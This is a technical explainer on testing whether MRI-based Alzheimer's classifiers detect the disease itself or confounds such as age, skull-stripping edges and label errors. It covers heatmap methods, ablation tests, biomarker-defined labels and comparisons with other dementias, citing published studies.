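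Testing for the usual age bias would mean training one classifier on mostly older patients and younger controls and another on balanced data, then comparing them on a test set with the age pattern reversed. Finding enough people is difficult. If ages in Wen and colleagues' ADNI sample follow a bell curve, it has about 88 patients over 80 and 74 controls under 70 for the biased training set, and about 88 patients under 70 and 55 controls over 80 for the reversed test set. Dividing everyone at 75, as Xia and colleagues did, gives larger groups but a smaller age difference between them. Shortcut testing avoids this problem because it can use the whole cohort, but it requires training the network many times.

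## Find which parts of the image drive the decision

Experiments that change the link between age and diagnosis can show that a classifier uses age, but not where in the scan that information comes from. To find the source, researchers usually make a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed to the output. A heatmap doesn't show whether a region mattered because of its size, shape or brightness, or what made the region look that way.

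### How three heatmap methods work

Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. Researchers blank out a small block of the scan, run the classifier again and record how much the probability of its chosen diagnosis changes. They repeat this block by block across the whole brain. Chattopadhyay, Joshy and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Explainable AI Models for MRI-based Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, used cubes seven voxels wide. They recorded the size of each change but not its direction, so blanking out a block that appears bright in their maps could have raised or lowered the probability.

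Grad-CAM usually works from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer contains a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the head the network detected each of its learned patterns. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if a feature map became slightly stronger, and uses the average over the map as its weight:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Bright areas show where the network detected patterns that raise the score. The map's resolution is low. If the network halves the grid four times, each cell covers a cube 16 voxels wide, or about 16 mm. A cell over the hippocampus would also cover part of the fluid-filled ventricle beside it, which widens with both ageing and disease. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this map by a second one calculated voxel by voxel.

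Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score and divides it among the network's units, layer by layer, until it reaches the voxels. Each unit passes its share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) × Rⱼ

R is a unit's relevance, zᵢⱼ is the positive input that unit i gave to unit j, and the sum over h covers all the units that fed j. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and received inputs of 4 and 2, the units that supplied them get relevances of 2 and 1. Total relevance is the same in every layer, so the voxels' relevances add up to the score. This version ignores inputs that lowered the score. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) used it in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions* to explain an ADNI classifier with an accuracy of 88%.

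They compared LRP with guided backpropagation, which maps how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each voxel. Those maps were about as bright for controls as for patients, and brightest for people the network had misclassified, whose scores were probably easy to change. The LRP maps were much brighter for patients than for controls. Part of that difference comes from the method itself, because LRP divides the Alzheimer's score among the voxels and controls have low scores.

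### Summarising a heatmap over a brain atlas

To compare people or networks, researchers add up the heatmap within each region of a brain atlas, a template that gives every voxel an anatomical name. Böhle and colleagues used three summaries: the sum of relevance in a region, the density (the sum divided by the number of voxels) and the gain (the patient's sum divided by the average sum in controls). The choice can decide which region looks most important, as in this invented example:

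| Region | Voxels | Sum, patient | Density | Sum, controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 400,000 | 40 | 0.0001 | 32 | 1.25 |
| Hippocampus | 7,000 | 7 | 0.001 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A patch of temporal cortex | 2,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 10 |

In Böhle and colleagues' results, larger regions mostly had larger sums. The gain was highest in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and amygdala, but the ranking changed considerably when they altered LRP's settings, probably because dividing by a number near zero inflates small differences. The atlas also marks where a structure should be after software fits the brain to a template, so in a badly shrunken brain, some voxels labelled "hippocampus" may contain fluid.

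### Skull-stripping and the brain's outline

Heatmaps can expose unintended cues that a network uses. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied a routine preparation step in which software deletes the skull, eyes and scalp, leaving the brain on a black background. They used 990 3 T ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls. They matched the groups on sex and age (averages of 75.3 and 75.1 years) and kept all of each person's scans in the same data split.

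They prepared eight versions of the scans. Four kept the skull and four did not. Each set of four had one ordinary version and three in pure black and white, in which voxels above a brightness threshold became white and the rest black. The researchers trained the same small 3D network up to 30 times on each version, with these average accuracies:

| Version | Skull present | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
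| Ordinary | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by 10.5 points. If each of the 360 people is counted once, the margin of error on this difference is about 6 points, so the difference is probably real. In the skull-stripped scans, discarding all the shading inside the brain lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The low threshold left little more than a white silhouette of the brain, and the network still classified 78% of scans correctly. This fits the LRP maps of the skull-stripped scans, where relevance lay mainly along the brain's outer contour.

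Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut. The software had created a sharp edge between brain and background, and the network used that edge instead of finer changes in the tissue. But the edge also reflects real atrophy, because a brain that loses tissue pulls away from the skull and its grooves widen. Fitting the scans to a template removed only some of these differences, so the network may have used the edge to detect real shrinkage.

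With the skull still present, the high-threshold version of the scans reached 78.0%, about 7 points more than ordinary scans. That version makes the ventricles and the area around the hippocampus stand out, so the network seems to use whichever edges have the strongest contrast, and removing the skull is only one way to produce such edges. This favours real atrophy as the source of the information.

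The second result favours the artefact. When Tinauer and colleagues tested the networks on Austrian scans, removing the skull no longer helped: accuracy was 72.9% without the skull and 72.3% with it. The silhouette networks fell to 58.5%. Although the preparation steps were identical, skull-stripping had produced a consistent offset in brain volume between the Austrian and ADNI scans. A network that had learned where the edge lies in ADNI patients would misjudge brains whose edges the software had drawn slightly further in or out. (The Austrian patients and controls came from separate studies, so other differences may have affected these figures too.)

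Close matching on age and sex did not prevent any of this, because matching only breaks the link between the diagnosis and the matched variables. Recruitment site is another variable that can stay linked to the diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues list the sites of the 3,269 scans from which they drew their sample, and several sites supplied only patients or only controls. Assigning each scan the diagnosis over-represented at its site would give a balanced accuracy of 70%, close to the 71.1% of the network trained on ordinary scans with the skull. The 70% is too optimistic because the rule was fitted to the same scans it was tested on, many of which are repeat scans of the same people. There is no evidence that the networks used site, but matching on age and sex would not have prevented it.

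### Why a bright hippocampus is not proof

Most published heatmaps look more reassuring than a highlighted outline. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes three analyses of Alzheimer's classifiers, all of which identified the hippocampus and other temporal structures as important. These results alone do not show that the classifiers had learned to detect the disease.

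But the hippocampus also shrinks in healthy ageing and in some other diseases. A heatmap shows which region raised the score, not why that region is small. In the invented example used earlier, a classifier without age adjustment wrongly flagged a healthy 88-year-old with a hippocampal volume of 6.2 cm³. A heatmap of that mistake would highlight the hippocampus, as it would for an Alzheimer's patient with the same volume.

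Böhle and colleagues found this pattern in real scans. Controls whom the network mistook for patients had relevance in much the same areas as correctly identified patients, but less of it. Among the correctly identified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). This is evidence that LRP responds to the size of the hippocampus, but it doesn't show why the hippocampus is small.

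A network trained to estimate age can still produce a map that highlights regions associated with Alzheimer's. *Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* reports that such a network's output was more sensitive to the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex in people with Alzheimer's pathology than in cognitively unimpaired people. The paper presents these maps as a source of hypotheses, not as direct evidence of tissue loss.

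### Comparing heatmaps with known atrophy

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, replaced visual impressions with a measurement. They trained networks on 250 ADNI patients and 252 controls, reaching an accuracy of 87%, and averaged the heatmaps of all the test scans. They then compared the result with a meta-analysis of 77 studies, covering 3,817 people, that had mapped tissue loss in Alzheimer's and mild cognitive impairment. The Dice score measures how far two marked areas, A and B, coincide:

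Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Wang and colleagues also made 10,000 artificial images from healthy scans and brightened the hippocampus in half of them, so they could test the methods where the right answer was known.

| Map | Dice with the meta-analysis | Dice with the altered hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.80 |
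| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| LRP | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Weights of a linear support vector machine | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients, the method with the best overlap, averages the sensitivity of the network's output to each voxel over a series of scaled copies of the scan. Its overlap of 0.55 is the highest from 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold. The other methods' figures were selected the same way, so all of them are upper limits. The network received only grey matter, so its heatmaps could not have shown a reliance on the skull or the ventricles.

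Ageing and Alzheimer's damage many of the same brain areas, so the heatmap of a network that detected only ageing might also overlap with the meta-analysis. The study did not compare its heatmap with a map of normal ageing. Computing that Dice score as well would show whether the heatmap more closely resembles the pattern of ageing or of Alzheimer's.

### Set the disease map beside an age map

A more direct comparison uses a second network with the same design, trained to estimate age from healthy people's scans. Lam, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *3D Grid-Attention Networks for Interpretable Age and Alzheimer's Disease Prediction*, using ADNI scans from 329 patients and 687 controls. Their disease network was 86.8% accurate, and their age network was off by an average of 4.0 years for controls. Each network contained two attention modules, which weight every location in the brain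 before the final prediction. The first works on simpler features than the second.

For each person, Lam and colleagues marked the locations with the highest weights in each network and calculated the Jaccard score, the area marked in both divided by the area marked in either. The table gives the averages for controls. The last column gives the estimated overlap of two unrelated maps, assuming the weights roughly follow a bell curve.

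| Locations marked | First module | Second module | Unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations above average | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| More than 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| More than 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Lam and colleagues emphasize that the maps overlapped less in the second module. But by the rough standard in the last column, even that module's most heavily weighted locations overlapped far more than expected by chance. Its wider maps did not overlap much more than unrelated maps would (0.10 in controls and 0.20 in patients, against about 0.18). The two networks therefore seem to share a core of important locations but differ elsewhere. The disease network concentrated on the ventricles, while the age network drew on a much larger area.

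An overlap score needs a baseline, because two disease networks trained from different random starting points also produce somewhat different maps. Researchers can first measure how much those two disease maps overlap. If the disease and age maps overlap almost as much, the heatmaps are not evidence that the classifier detects more than ageing. They don't prove that it uses age either, because the disease affects many of the same regions. Achara and colleagues used similar reasoning when they correlated regional ranks for sex and race.

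An age map can also suggest an explanation for bright spots that look meaningless. Nicolae and Mocanu (2026), in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, applied Grad-CAM to a classifier trained on ADNI slices. On many slices, the bright areas fell on the skull, neck, eye sockets or empty background. *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis* found that fat behind the eyes was prominent in the maps of a network that estimated age from T1-weighted scans. A disease classifier that highlights the eye sockets might therefore be picking up age, although Nicolae and Mocanu did not test this.

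### Remove a region, or train without it

Changing part of the image tests a region's role more directly than mapping the classifier's decision on an unchanged image. The simplest change is to blank out the hippocampus and rerun the trained classifier. This can mislead because fluid is nearly black on a T1-weighted scan, so a blanked hippocampus may look wasted and could raise the Alzheimer's score. A better method is to replace the hippocampus with another person's, fitted to the same space. Giving a patient the hippocampus of a control of the same age should lower the score if the classifier responds to disease there. Giving a 65-year-old control the hippocampus of an 85-year-old control shows how much ageing of the hippocampus alone raises the score.

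Researchers can also train new networks on part of the image. In Wen and colleagues' ADNI experiments, a network limited to the region around the hippocampus did better than one given the whole brain. Nicolae and Mocanu cropped each scan to the medial temporal lobe, and accuracy in separating controls, MCI and Alzheimer's rose from 58.7% to 65.1%. That is only four more correct scans in a test set of 63, from a single training run, so the gain could easily be chance.

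The opposite test is to train a network on everything except the hippocampus. If accuracy barely falls, the rest of the brain contains much of the same information, and the hippocampus was not essential to the original result, even if it was bright in the heatmap. The blanked area must have the same size and shape in everyone. If it followed each person's hippocampus, its outline would reveal the volume that the researchers meant to hide, much as skull-stripping reveals the size of the brain.

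A classifier that performs well using only the hippocampus may still be confounded by age. Relative to the effect of the disease, ageing shrinks the hippocampus less than it shrinks white matter, so a hippocampal classifier should be less sensitive to age than one based on white matter. Its errors still need checking by age band. It may also miss patients whose disease largely spares the hippocampus. *Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features* (2026) found that measurements from across the brain identified such patients better than hippocampal volume did.

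Nicolae and Mocanu ran a related test on models that combined scans with other data. They trained each model to match a person's scan with either cognitive scores or regional brain volumes, and gave it a separate output that used only the scan. The full model classified 87.3% of people correctly into the three groups with cognitive scores, and 73.0% with volumes. But when the scan-only outputs had to distinguish MCI from normal cognition, the model trained with scores classified 22 of 42 scans correctly, near chance, while the one trained with volumes classified 31 correctly. Nicolae and Mocanu suggest that cognitive scores nearly determine the label, so the model trained with them could predict it without learning much about atrophy. The test is small, but it shows that a model can have high accuracy on combined data even when it gets little information from the scan.

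### Edit the scan to add ageing or disease

Image generators allow a more realistic intervention. In *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling*, Wan, Jafrasteh and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 31,713 pairs of ADNI scans, each pair showing the same person at two ages. Diffusion models produce an image by gradually removing noise. This one generates the later scan from the first scan, the person's sex, and a chosen future age and diagnosis. Training also penalised errors in the boundaries of grey and white matter to keep the anatomy plausible.

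Such a model can supply two versions of the same person's future, one with normal cognition and one with Alzheimer's. Running a classifier on both gives separate estimates of its response to ageing and disease:

ageing effect = score(older, normal) − score(original)

disease effect = score(older, Alzheimer's) − score(older, normal)

The second line compares two images of one person at the same age, so in principle only the disease differs. A classifier that detects Alzheimer's should have a large disease effect and an ageing effect near zero.

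This test depends on the quality of the edits. If a generator barely changes the scan when someone asks for Alzheimer's, a steady classifier score is uninformative. Wan and colleagues' model responded between 3.5 and 31.5 times as strongly to the requested age and clinical details as BrLP, a leading earlier generator. They also cite evidence that near-perfect synthetic scans can contain anatomical errors that experts struggle to notice, so a realistic appearance is not enough. Researchers should therefore first measure whether the hippocampus and ventricles in the edited scans change at the rates seen in real people.

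A generator can also reproduce the confounding the test is supposed to detect. It learns what "Alzheimer's" looks like from the cohort's labels, so its edits can include any other difference between patients and controls. If the classifier was trained on the same cohort, it may respond to that difference and appear to have recognised the disease.

Some simulated scans do not separate the effects of Alzheimer's from those of ageing. *Semi-disentangled spatiotemporal implicit neural representations of longitudinal neuroimaging data for trajectory classification* (2025) simulates Alzheimer's by speeding up healthy ageing, using a generator trained only on scans of cognitively healthy people. This suits the paper's aim of classifying trajectories over time. But in a single scan, the simulated patient has the brain of an older healthy person, so a classifier that detected only age would pass a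 test on such scans.

### Unstable and conflicting maps

Heatmaps can change between training runs even when the classifier's accuracy does not. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a comparison of heatmaps from Alzheimer's networks trained several times in the same way. Occlusion maps differed between runs about ten times as much as maps from LRP and two gradient methods, and LRP was the most repeatable overall. However, a repeatable method can still give the same wrong answer every time.

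Different methods can also give different results for the same network. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' averages over 100 people, guided Grad-CAM highlighted the ventricles in fine detail, while occlusion produced coarse blocks. The ranking of methods can change with the images used. When Wang and colleagues made all their artificial images from one person's scan, the support vector machine's weights matched the altered hippocampus better (Dice 0.69) than guided Grad-CAM (0.59) or LRP (0.58). When they used 250 people's scans, those weights gave the worst match of the four methods.

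Average heatmaps can hide large differences between patients. Böhle and colleagues show two patients whom the network scored above 90% for Alzheimer's. Relevance was concentrated in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, in one patient, and mainly in frontal areas and the upper temporal lobe in the other. The patients may have had different patterns of atrophy, or the network may have used something unrelated to the disease in one of them. The heatmaps alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

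Researchers can guard against some of these problems by training several networks, applying at least two heatmap methods and trusting only the regions that recur. They can also replace a network's trained weights with random ones and make the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the structure of the image rather than what the network learned.

### Errors in outlining brain regions

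Most of these tests rely on segmentation software, which outlines each structure in a scan. If the outlines are less accurate for some groups of people, the regional sums, crops and volume checks based on them are also less accurate for those groups.

In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025) tested four segmentation tools on the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. They trained each tool separately on Black women, Black men, white women and white men, then compared the results with an expert's hand-drawn outlines. The right nucleus accumbens averaged 677 mm³ in the expert's outlines. ANTs, a traditional tool that copies outlines from example brains, measured 618 mm³ when its examples were white men and 492 mm³ when they were Black men. The four versions of nnU-Net, a neural network, measured between 638 and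 665 mm³.

ANTs and a second neural network, UNesT, were significantly more accurate when the training and test groups were of the same race. The errors also changed the study's conclusions about anatomy. The hand-drawn volumes differed by race, but this difference disappeared in the volumes from 15 of the 16 trained models, and the remaining model showed it on only one side of the brain. The models' volumes still differed by sex.

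Danaee and colleagues also describe an earlier study of FastSurferCNN, the network behind the FastSurfer software that Nicolae and Mocanu used to find the medial temporal lobe. In that study, researchers retrained the network on different mixes of people and found that its accuracy varied by sex and race in some structures, with race having the larger effect.

Danaee and colleagues' participants were all aged 22 to 35, so their results don't show how the tools perform on an older person's hippocampus. Researchers can test this by having an expert outline the hippocampus in a sample of patients and controls from each age band, sex and racial group. They should report how closely the software's outlines overlap with the expert's, and whether its volumes are too large or too small in each group. Random errors only add noise, but software that consistently underestimates the hippocampus in older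 people would make healthy ageing look like disease.

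## Test on confirmed Alzheimer's disease and on other causes of brain shrinkage

A classifier that has learned to recognise real shrinkage of the hippocampus may still not be detecting Alzheimer's, because several other diseases shrink the hippocampus too. Comparing patients with healthy controls can't reveal this problem, because healthy people have little shrinkage beyond what ageing causes. Unusual shrinkage will therefore set the patients apart, whatever caused it.

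Most studies have nevertheless compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy controls. Pellegrini, Ballerini and colleagues reviewed 111 studies from 2006 to 2016 in *Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia* (2018). Of the 89 whose accuracy they analysed, 67 made this comparison, which they call clinically "the least important distinction". Only five of the 111 covered other types of dementia.

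Suppose a classifier flags 85% of Alzheimer's patients, 10% of healthy people and 65% of people with other dementias. Its likelihood ratio for Alzheimer's patients against healthy people is 8.5. But if a doctor sees a patient who clearly has dementia, with a 50% chance that it is Alzheimer's, the relevant ratio is 85/65, or about 1.3. A positive result then raises the probability of Alzheimer's to 57%, compared with 89% if the ratio were 8.5.

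### What "specific to Alzheimer's" can mean

"Specific to Alzheimer's" could mean that a classifier's score tracks amyloid and tau, that it responds to the typical pattern of atrophy, or that it identifies the clinical syndrome of gradual memory loss. These features often don't occur together. A patient with memory loss and a small hippocampus may have no amyloid, while memory and hippocampal size may both be normal in someone who has amyloid and tau. Researchers have to choose a meaning before they test a classifier, because the choice determines who counts as a patient.

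Experts disagree about which of these defines the disease. Jack, Andrews and colleagues (2024) define it by its biology in *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease*, which the US Alzheimer's Association commissioned. Under these criteria, an abnormal result on an amyloid PET scan, an approved spinal fluid test or a sufficiently accurate blood test is enough for a diagnosis, with or without symptoms. They list anatomical MRI as a marker of non-specific damage, useful for staging the disease but not for diagnosing it.

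Jack and colleagues' main evidence comes from autopsies. Of 4,637 people with symptoms and at least moderate amyloid plaques, 95% also had enough tau tangles for a pathological diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Among 252 people with such plaques but no symptoms, 74% did. Jack and colleagues compare silent pathology to a slow-growing cancer, and argue that many people never develop symptoms only because they die of something else first. They point to Down syndrome, in which the body overproduces amyloid. Almost everyone with the syndrome has Alzheimer's pathology by their mid-40s, and their lifetime risk of dementia was 95% in one study.

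To diagnose Alzheimer's disease, the International Working Group, a separate panel of dementia specialists, requires a recognised clinical syndrome as well as positive biomarkers. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) explain its position that most cognitively normal people with positive biomarkers are "at risk" and don't yet have the disease. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times that of a man without it. They accept the cancer comparison for Down syndrome and rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's, but not for the common form. They also object that, because older brains usually contain several kinds of pathology, a purely biological approach could eventually give a healthy person three diagnoses.

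The two groups largely agree about people who have both symptoms and positive biomarkers, and Jack and colleagues advise against testing healthy people outside research. The groups disagree mainly about whether a process in the brain is a disease before it does noticeable harm, which figures on risk can't settle. *From clinical judgment to biology* (2026) judged the working group's position more prudent for clinics. Jack and Frisoni, who come from opposite sides of the dispute, wrote in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* (2026) that the differences are not "just semantics".

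The dispute mainly affects how healthy people with amyloid are labelled when testing a classifier. They are cases under the first definition but mostly not under the second. Both definitions exclude patients who have memory loss but no amyloid.

### How often labels and biomarkers disagree

*Prevalence Estimates of Amyloid Abnormality Across the Alzheimer Disease Clinical Spectrum* (Jansen, Janssen et al., 2022) pooled data on 19,097 people from 85 cohorts, with a mean age of 69. Amyloid was abnormal in 87% of people with clinically diagnosed Alzheimer's dementia who had a PET scan, and in 79% of those who had a spinal fluid test. The other 13% and 21% had normal amyloid results despite their diagnosis. Amyloid was also abnormal in 51% of people with MCI and 24% of people with normal cognition.

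How well a clinical diagnosis predicts amyloid depends on the cohort. In the small research cohort of *The Amyloid, Tau, and Neurodegeneration (A/T/N) Classification*, 34 of 38 Alzheimer's patients and 5 of 61 controls had amyloid. Diagnoses in memory clinics seem to be less reliable. In the trial reported in *Clinical Effect of Early vs Late Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography*, PET found amyloid in 201 of 293 patients (69%) initially diagnosed with Alzheimer's and in 44 of 122 (36%) initially diagnosed with something else.

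Diagnostic labels are less reliable in older people. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Alzheimer's Amyloid Hypothesis and Antibody Therapy*, found that the share of cognitively normal people with amyloid rises from 10% at age 50 to 44% at age 90. *Updated Appropriate Use Criteria for Amyloid and Tau PET* reports that among people whose dementia mainly affects memory, the share with amyloid falls with age because other diseases of the memory structures become more common. Label errors may therefore partly explain any drop in a classifier's accuracy in the oldest age band.

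### What label errors do to measured accuracy

Suppose a classifier detects amyloid perfectly, but researchers score it against clinical labels. On Jansen and colleagues' PET figures, it would flag 87% of patients and 24% of controls, for a balanced accuracy of only 81.5%. If a classifier's output depends on amyloid and nothing else, then in general:

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (p − c) × (true accuracy − 0.5)

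Both accuracies are balanced accuracies, the first measured against the clinical label and the second against amyloid status. The share of people with amyloid is p among patients and c among controls. A classifier with 90% accuracy against amyloid status would have only 75% accuracy against the clinical label.

Wen and colleagues' best classifiers reached 88% and 89% in ADNI. If amyloid is about as common there as in Jansen and colleagues' data, a classifier that detected only amyloid could not score so well. These classifiers must then have used something associated with the clinical diagnosis whether or not amyloid is present, most obviously brain shrinkage.

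Label errors can therefore also make a classifier look better than it is. The next table shows a hypothetical classifier that detects brain shrinkage from any cause, tested on 100 patients and 100 controls. The group sizes are based on Jansen and colleagues' PET figures, but the numbers of people flagged are invented.

| Group | People | Flagged as Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with amyloid | 87 | 80 |
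| Patients without amyloid | 13 | 12 |
| Controls with amyloid | 24 | 3 |
| Controls without amyloid | 76 | 5 |

Its accuracy depends on who counts as a case:

| Definition of a case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Symptoms and amyloid (close to Dubois and colleagues) | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Amyloid alone (close to Jack and colleagues) | 75% | 81% | 78% |
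| Symptoms and amyloid, against amyloid-free controls only | 92% | 93% | 93% |

The last row has the highest accuracy because it leaves out the 37 people whose labels don't match their biomarkers. They include 12 patients without amyloid whom the classifier wrongly flagged.

### Confirmed patients against confirmed controls

Comparing dementia patients who have amyloid with healthy controls who don't is still the right place to start, because it removes the label errors. According to *SPARE-Tau*, developers trained SPARE-AD, a score of how Alzheimer's-like a brain looks on MRI, on only these two groups.

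Researchers should match the groups for age after checking biomarkers, because excluding people based on the results changes the groups' ages. If the share of controls with amyloid rises steadily from 10% at age 50 to 44% at age 90, a group of 100 controls aged 65 and 100 aged 85 would include about 23 younger and 40 older people with amyloid. Excluding them would lower the group's average age from 75 to 73.8. Excluding patients without amyloid also tends to remove older people, but it won't necessarily lower the patients' average age by the same amount.

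A good result on confirmed Alzheimer's cases shows that the classifier recognises people who have the disease, but a classifier that detects brain shrinkage from any cause would also pass.

### Frontotemporal, Lewy body and vascular dementia

Researchers have to test the classifier on people with other dementias to measure its specificity. Frontotemporal dementia shrinks the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. Dementia with Lewy bodies involves clumps of a protein called alpha-synuclein, and vascular dementia results from damaged blood vessels.

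In *Detecting Pathology‐Confirmed Neurodegenerative Patterns in Mixed‐Dementia*, Wang (2025) used autopsy findings as labels. The training data were T1-weighted scans of 423 people with dementia and 361 controls, taken while they were alive. The network has a separate output for each disease, since one person can have several. In cross-validation, its balanced accuracy was 84.4% for Alzheimer's, 83.9% for vascular dementia and 62.3% for Lewy body dementia. The Lewy body result is not far above chance, so a T1-weighted scan may show little that is specific to that disease.

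The Alzheimer's figure is encouraging but doesn't show that the classifier can tell Alzheimer's from other dementias. The controls presumably count as people without Alzheimer's, in which case they raise the accuracy because they are easy to classify. A stricter test would leave them out and compare Alzheimer's with each of the other dementias. Wang's abstract doesn't report this comparison or the participants' ages.

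The review *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* describes a system that Qiu and colleagues published in 2022, which sorts people into normal cognition, MCI, Alzheimer's and other dementias. It did about as well as neurologists, but it also used information beyond the scan, including demographics and cognitive tests.

A classifier can also use age to tell one disease from another. *The value of FDG combined with PiB PET* describes a memory clinic where 94 patients initially diagnosed with Alzheimer's averaged 67.1 years and 14 with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia averaged 63.7. By the formula from the age audit, age alone would separate these groups with an AUC of about 0.62, though this is a rough estimate because the second group has only 14 patients. A classifier that labelled older-looking brains as Alzheimer's could therefore score above chance without recognising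 either disease, so researchers need to repeat the audit for every pair of diseases. They also need biomarkers to check the diagnoses, because PET found amyloid in only 68 of the 94 Alzheimer's patients, and in 7 of the 25 patients with frontotemporal diseases of any kind.

### LATE and hippocampal sclerosis

People with limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy (LATE) are the hardest cases for a classifier that relies on the hippocampus. In this disease of old age, the protein TDP-43 builds up in the brain's memory structures and causes memory loss much like that of Alzheimer's. Hippocampal sclerosis, a severe loss of nerve cells with scarring, often accompanies LATE.

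*Lower amygdala and hippocampal volume correlates with TDP‐43 load* compared brain scans taken after death from 51 donors with Alzheimer's or Lewy body diseases. The 17 with LATE had a significantly smaller hippocampus and amygdala than the 34 without it. The groups were matched for age, sex and how far tau had spread, so these are unlikely to explain the difference.

Living people with LATE are hard to identify for testing because the disease has no established biomarker, as *Utility of the Amygdalar Atrophy Scale* points out. Researchers often infer it partly from the MRI scan. That paper's framework combines a visual rating of the amygdala with Alzheimer's biomarkers. In *Enrichment of patients with concomitant limbic‐predominant age‐related TDP‐43 encephalopathy (LATE)*, Mundada, Lyu and colleagues (2025) labelled ADNI participants as probably having LATE alongside Alzheimer's if their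 hippocampal volume was in the lowest quarter. Such labels may help to select people for trials, but they can't provide a fair test of an MRI classifier because they are partly derived from the scan itself (label leakage).

*Characterizing Individuals Fulfilling Clinical Criteria for Limbic-Predominant Age-Related TDP-43 Encephalopathy* reports how common these cases were at an Amsterdam memory clinic. Of 3,606 patients, 56 met the criteria for probable LATE, 127 for LATE with Alzheimer's and 1,675 for Alzheimer's without LATE. The criteria again included atrophy. The patients were only 66 on average, and LATE is probably more common in clinics that see older people.

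Autopsy labels avoid the circularity. In *Predicting Limbic‐predominant Age‐related TDP‐43 Encephalopathy*, Tazwar, Evia and colleagues (2025) first trained a classifier on 863 brains scanned after death to separate advanced LATE from early or absent LATE, as a step towards a marker for living people.

Researchers could test an Alzheimer's classifier on similar cases, using earlier scans of people whose autopsies found LATE but little Alzheimer's pathology. If it flags them as often as it flags confirmed Alzheimer's patients of the same age, it is detecting hippocampal loss. The test would need a fair number of cases, because if a classifier flagged 12 of 17 people, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would run from 47% to 87%.

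### Atypical Alzheimer's

A classifier that relies on the hippocampus can also miss Alzheimer's cases in which the hippocampus is spared. At least a quarter of Alzheimer's patients have no memory problems at first, according to *Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features*. Their first symptoms may instead affect language, vision, behaviour or movement, and doctors often misdiagnose them.

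These variants differ in age as well as anatomy. *Differential trajectories of hypometabolism across cognitively-defined Alzheimer's disease subgroups* grouped 384 amyloid-positive ADNI patients by their worst cognitive ability. Memory was clearly the worst in 135 patients, visuospatial ability in 44, language in 22 and planning in 8. The language group averaged 81.0 years and the memory group 76.3, so age alone would distinguish these two groups with an AUC of about 0.71.

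The January 2026 study of non-amnestic Alzheimer's was closer to what a doctor has to decide, which is whether someone with cognitive impairment but a fairly good memory has Alzheimer's or something else. The researchers confirmed the diagnoses with PET, spinal fluid or autopsy. In data from ADNI and the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), they classed Alzheimer's patients as atypical if they scored above an education-adjusted cut-off for story recall. The comparison group had cognitive impairment from any cause other than Alzheimer's or head injury, and had tested negative for amyloid, tau or both.

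For each scan, software measured volume, thickness and surface area across the cortex. The researchers then removed the effects of age, sex and head size with slopes fitted to healthy controls who had tested negative for Alzheimer's pathology. Random forests learned to separate the two groups in five-fold cross-validation. The clinical inputs were age, education, family history and five cognitive tests. The published rates imply these counts:

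| Inputs | NACC: patients found (of 29) | NACC: false positives (of 59) | ADNI: patients found (of 87) | ADNI: false positives (of 137) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 6 | 12 | 61 | 41 |
| Clinical information | 19 | 7 | 67 | 10 |
| MRI, whole brain | 20 | 8 | 56 | 21 |
| MRI and clinical information | 20 | 6 | 67 | 8 |

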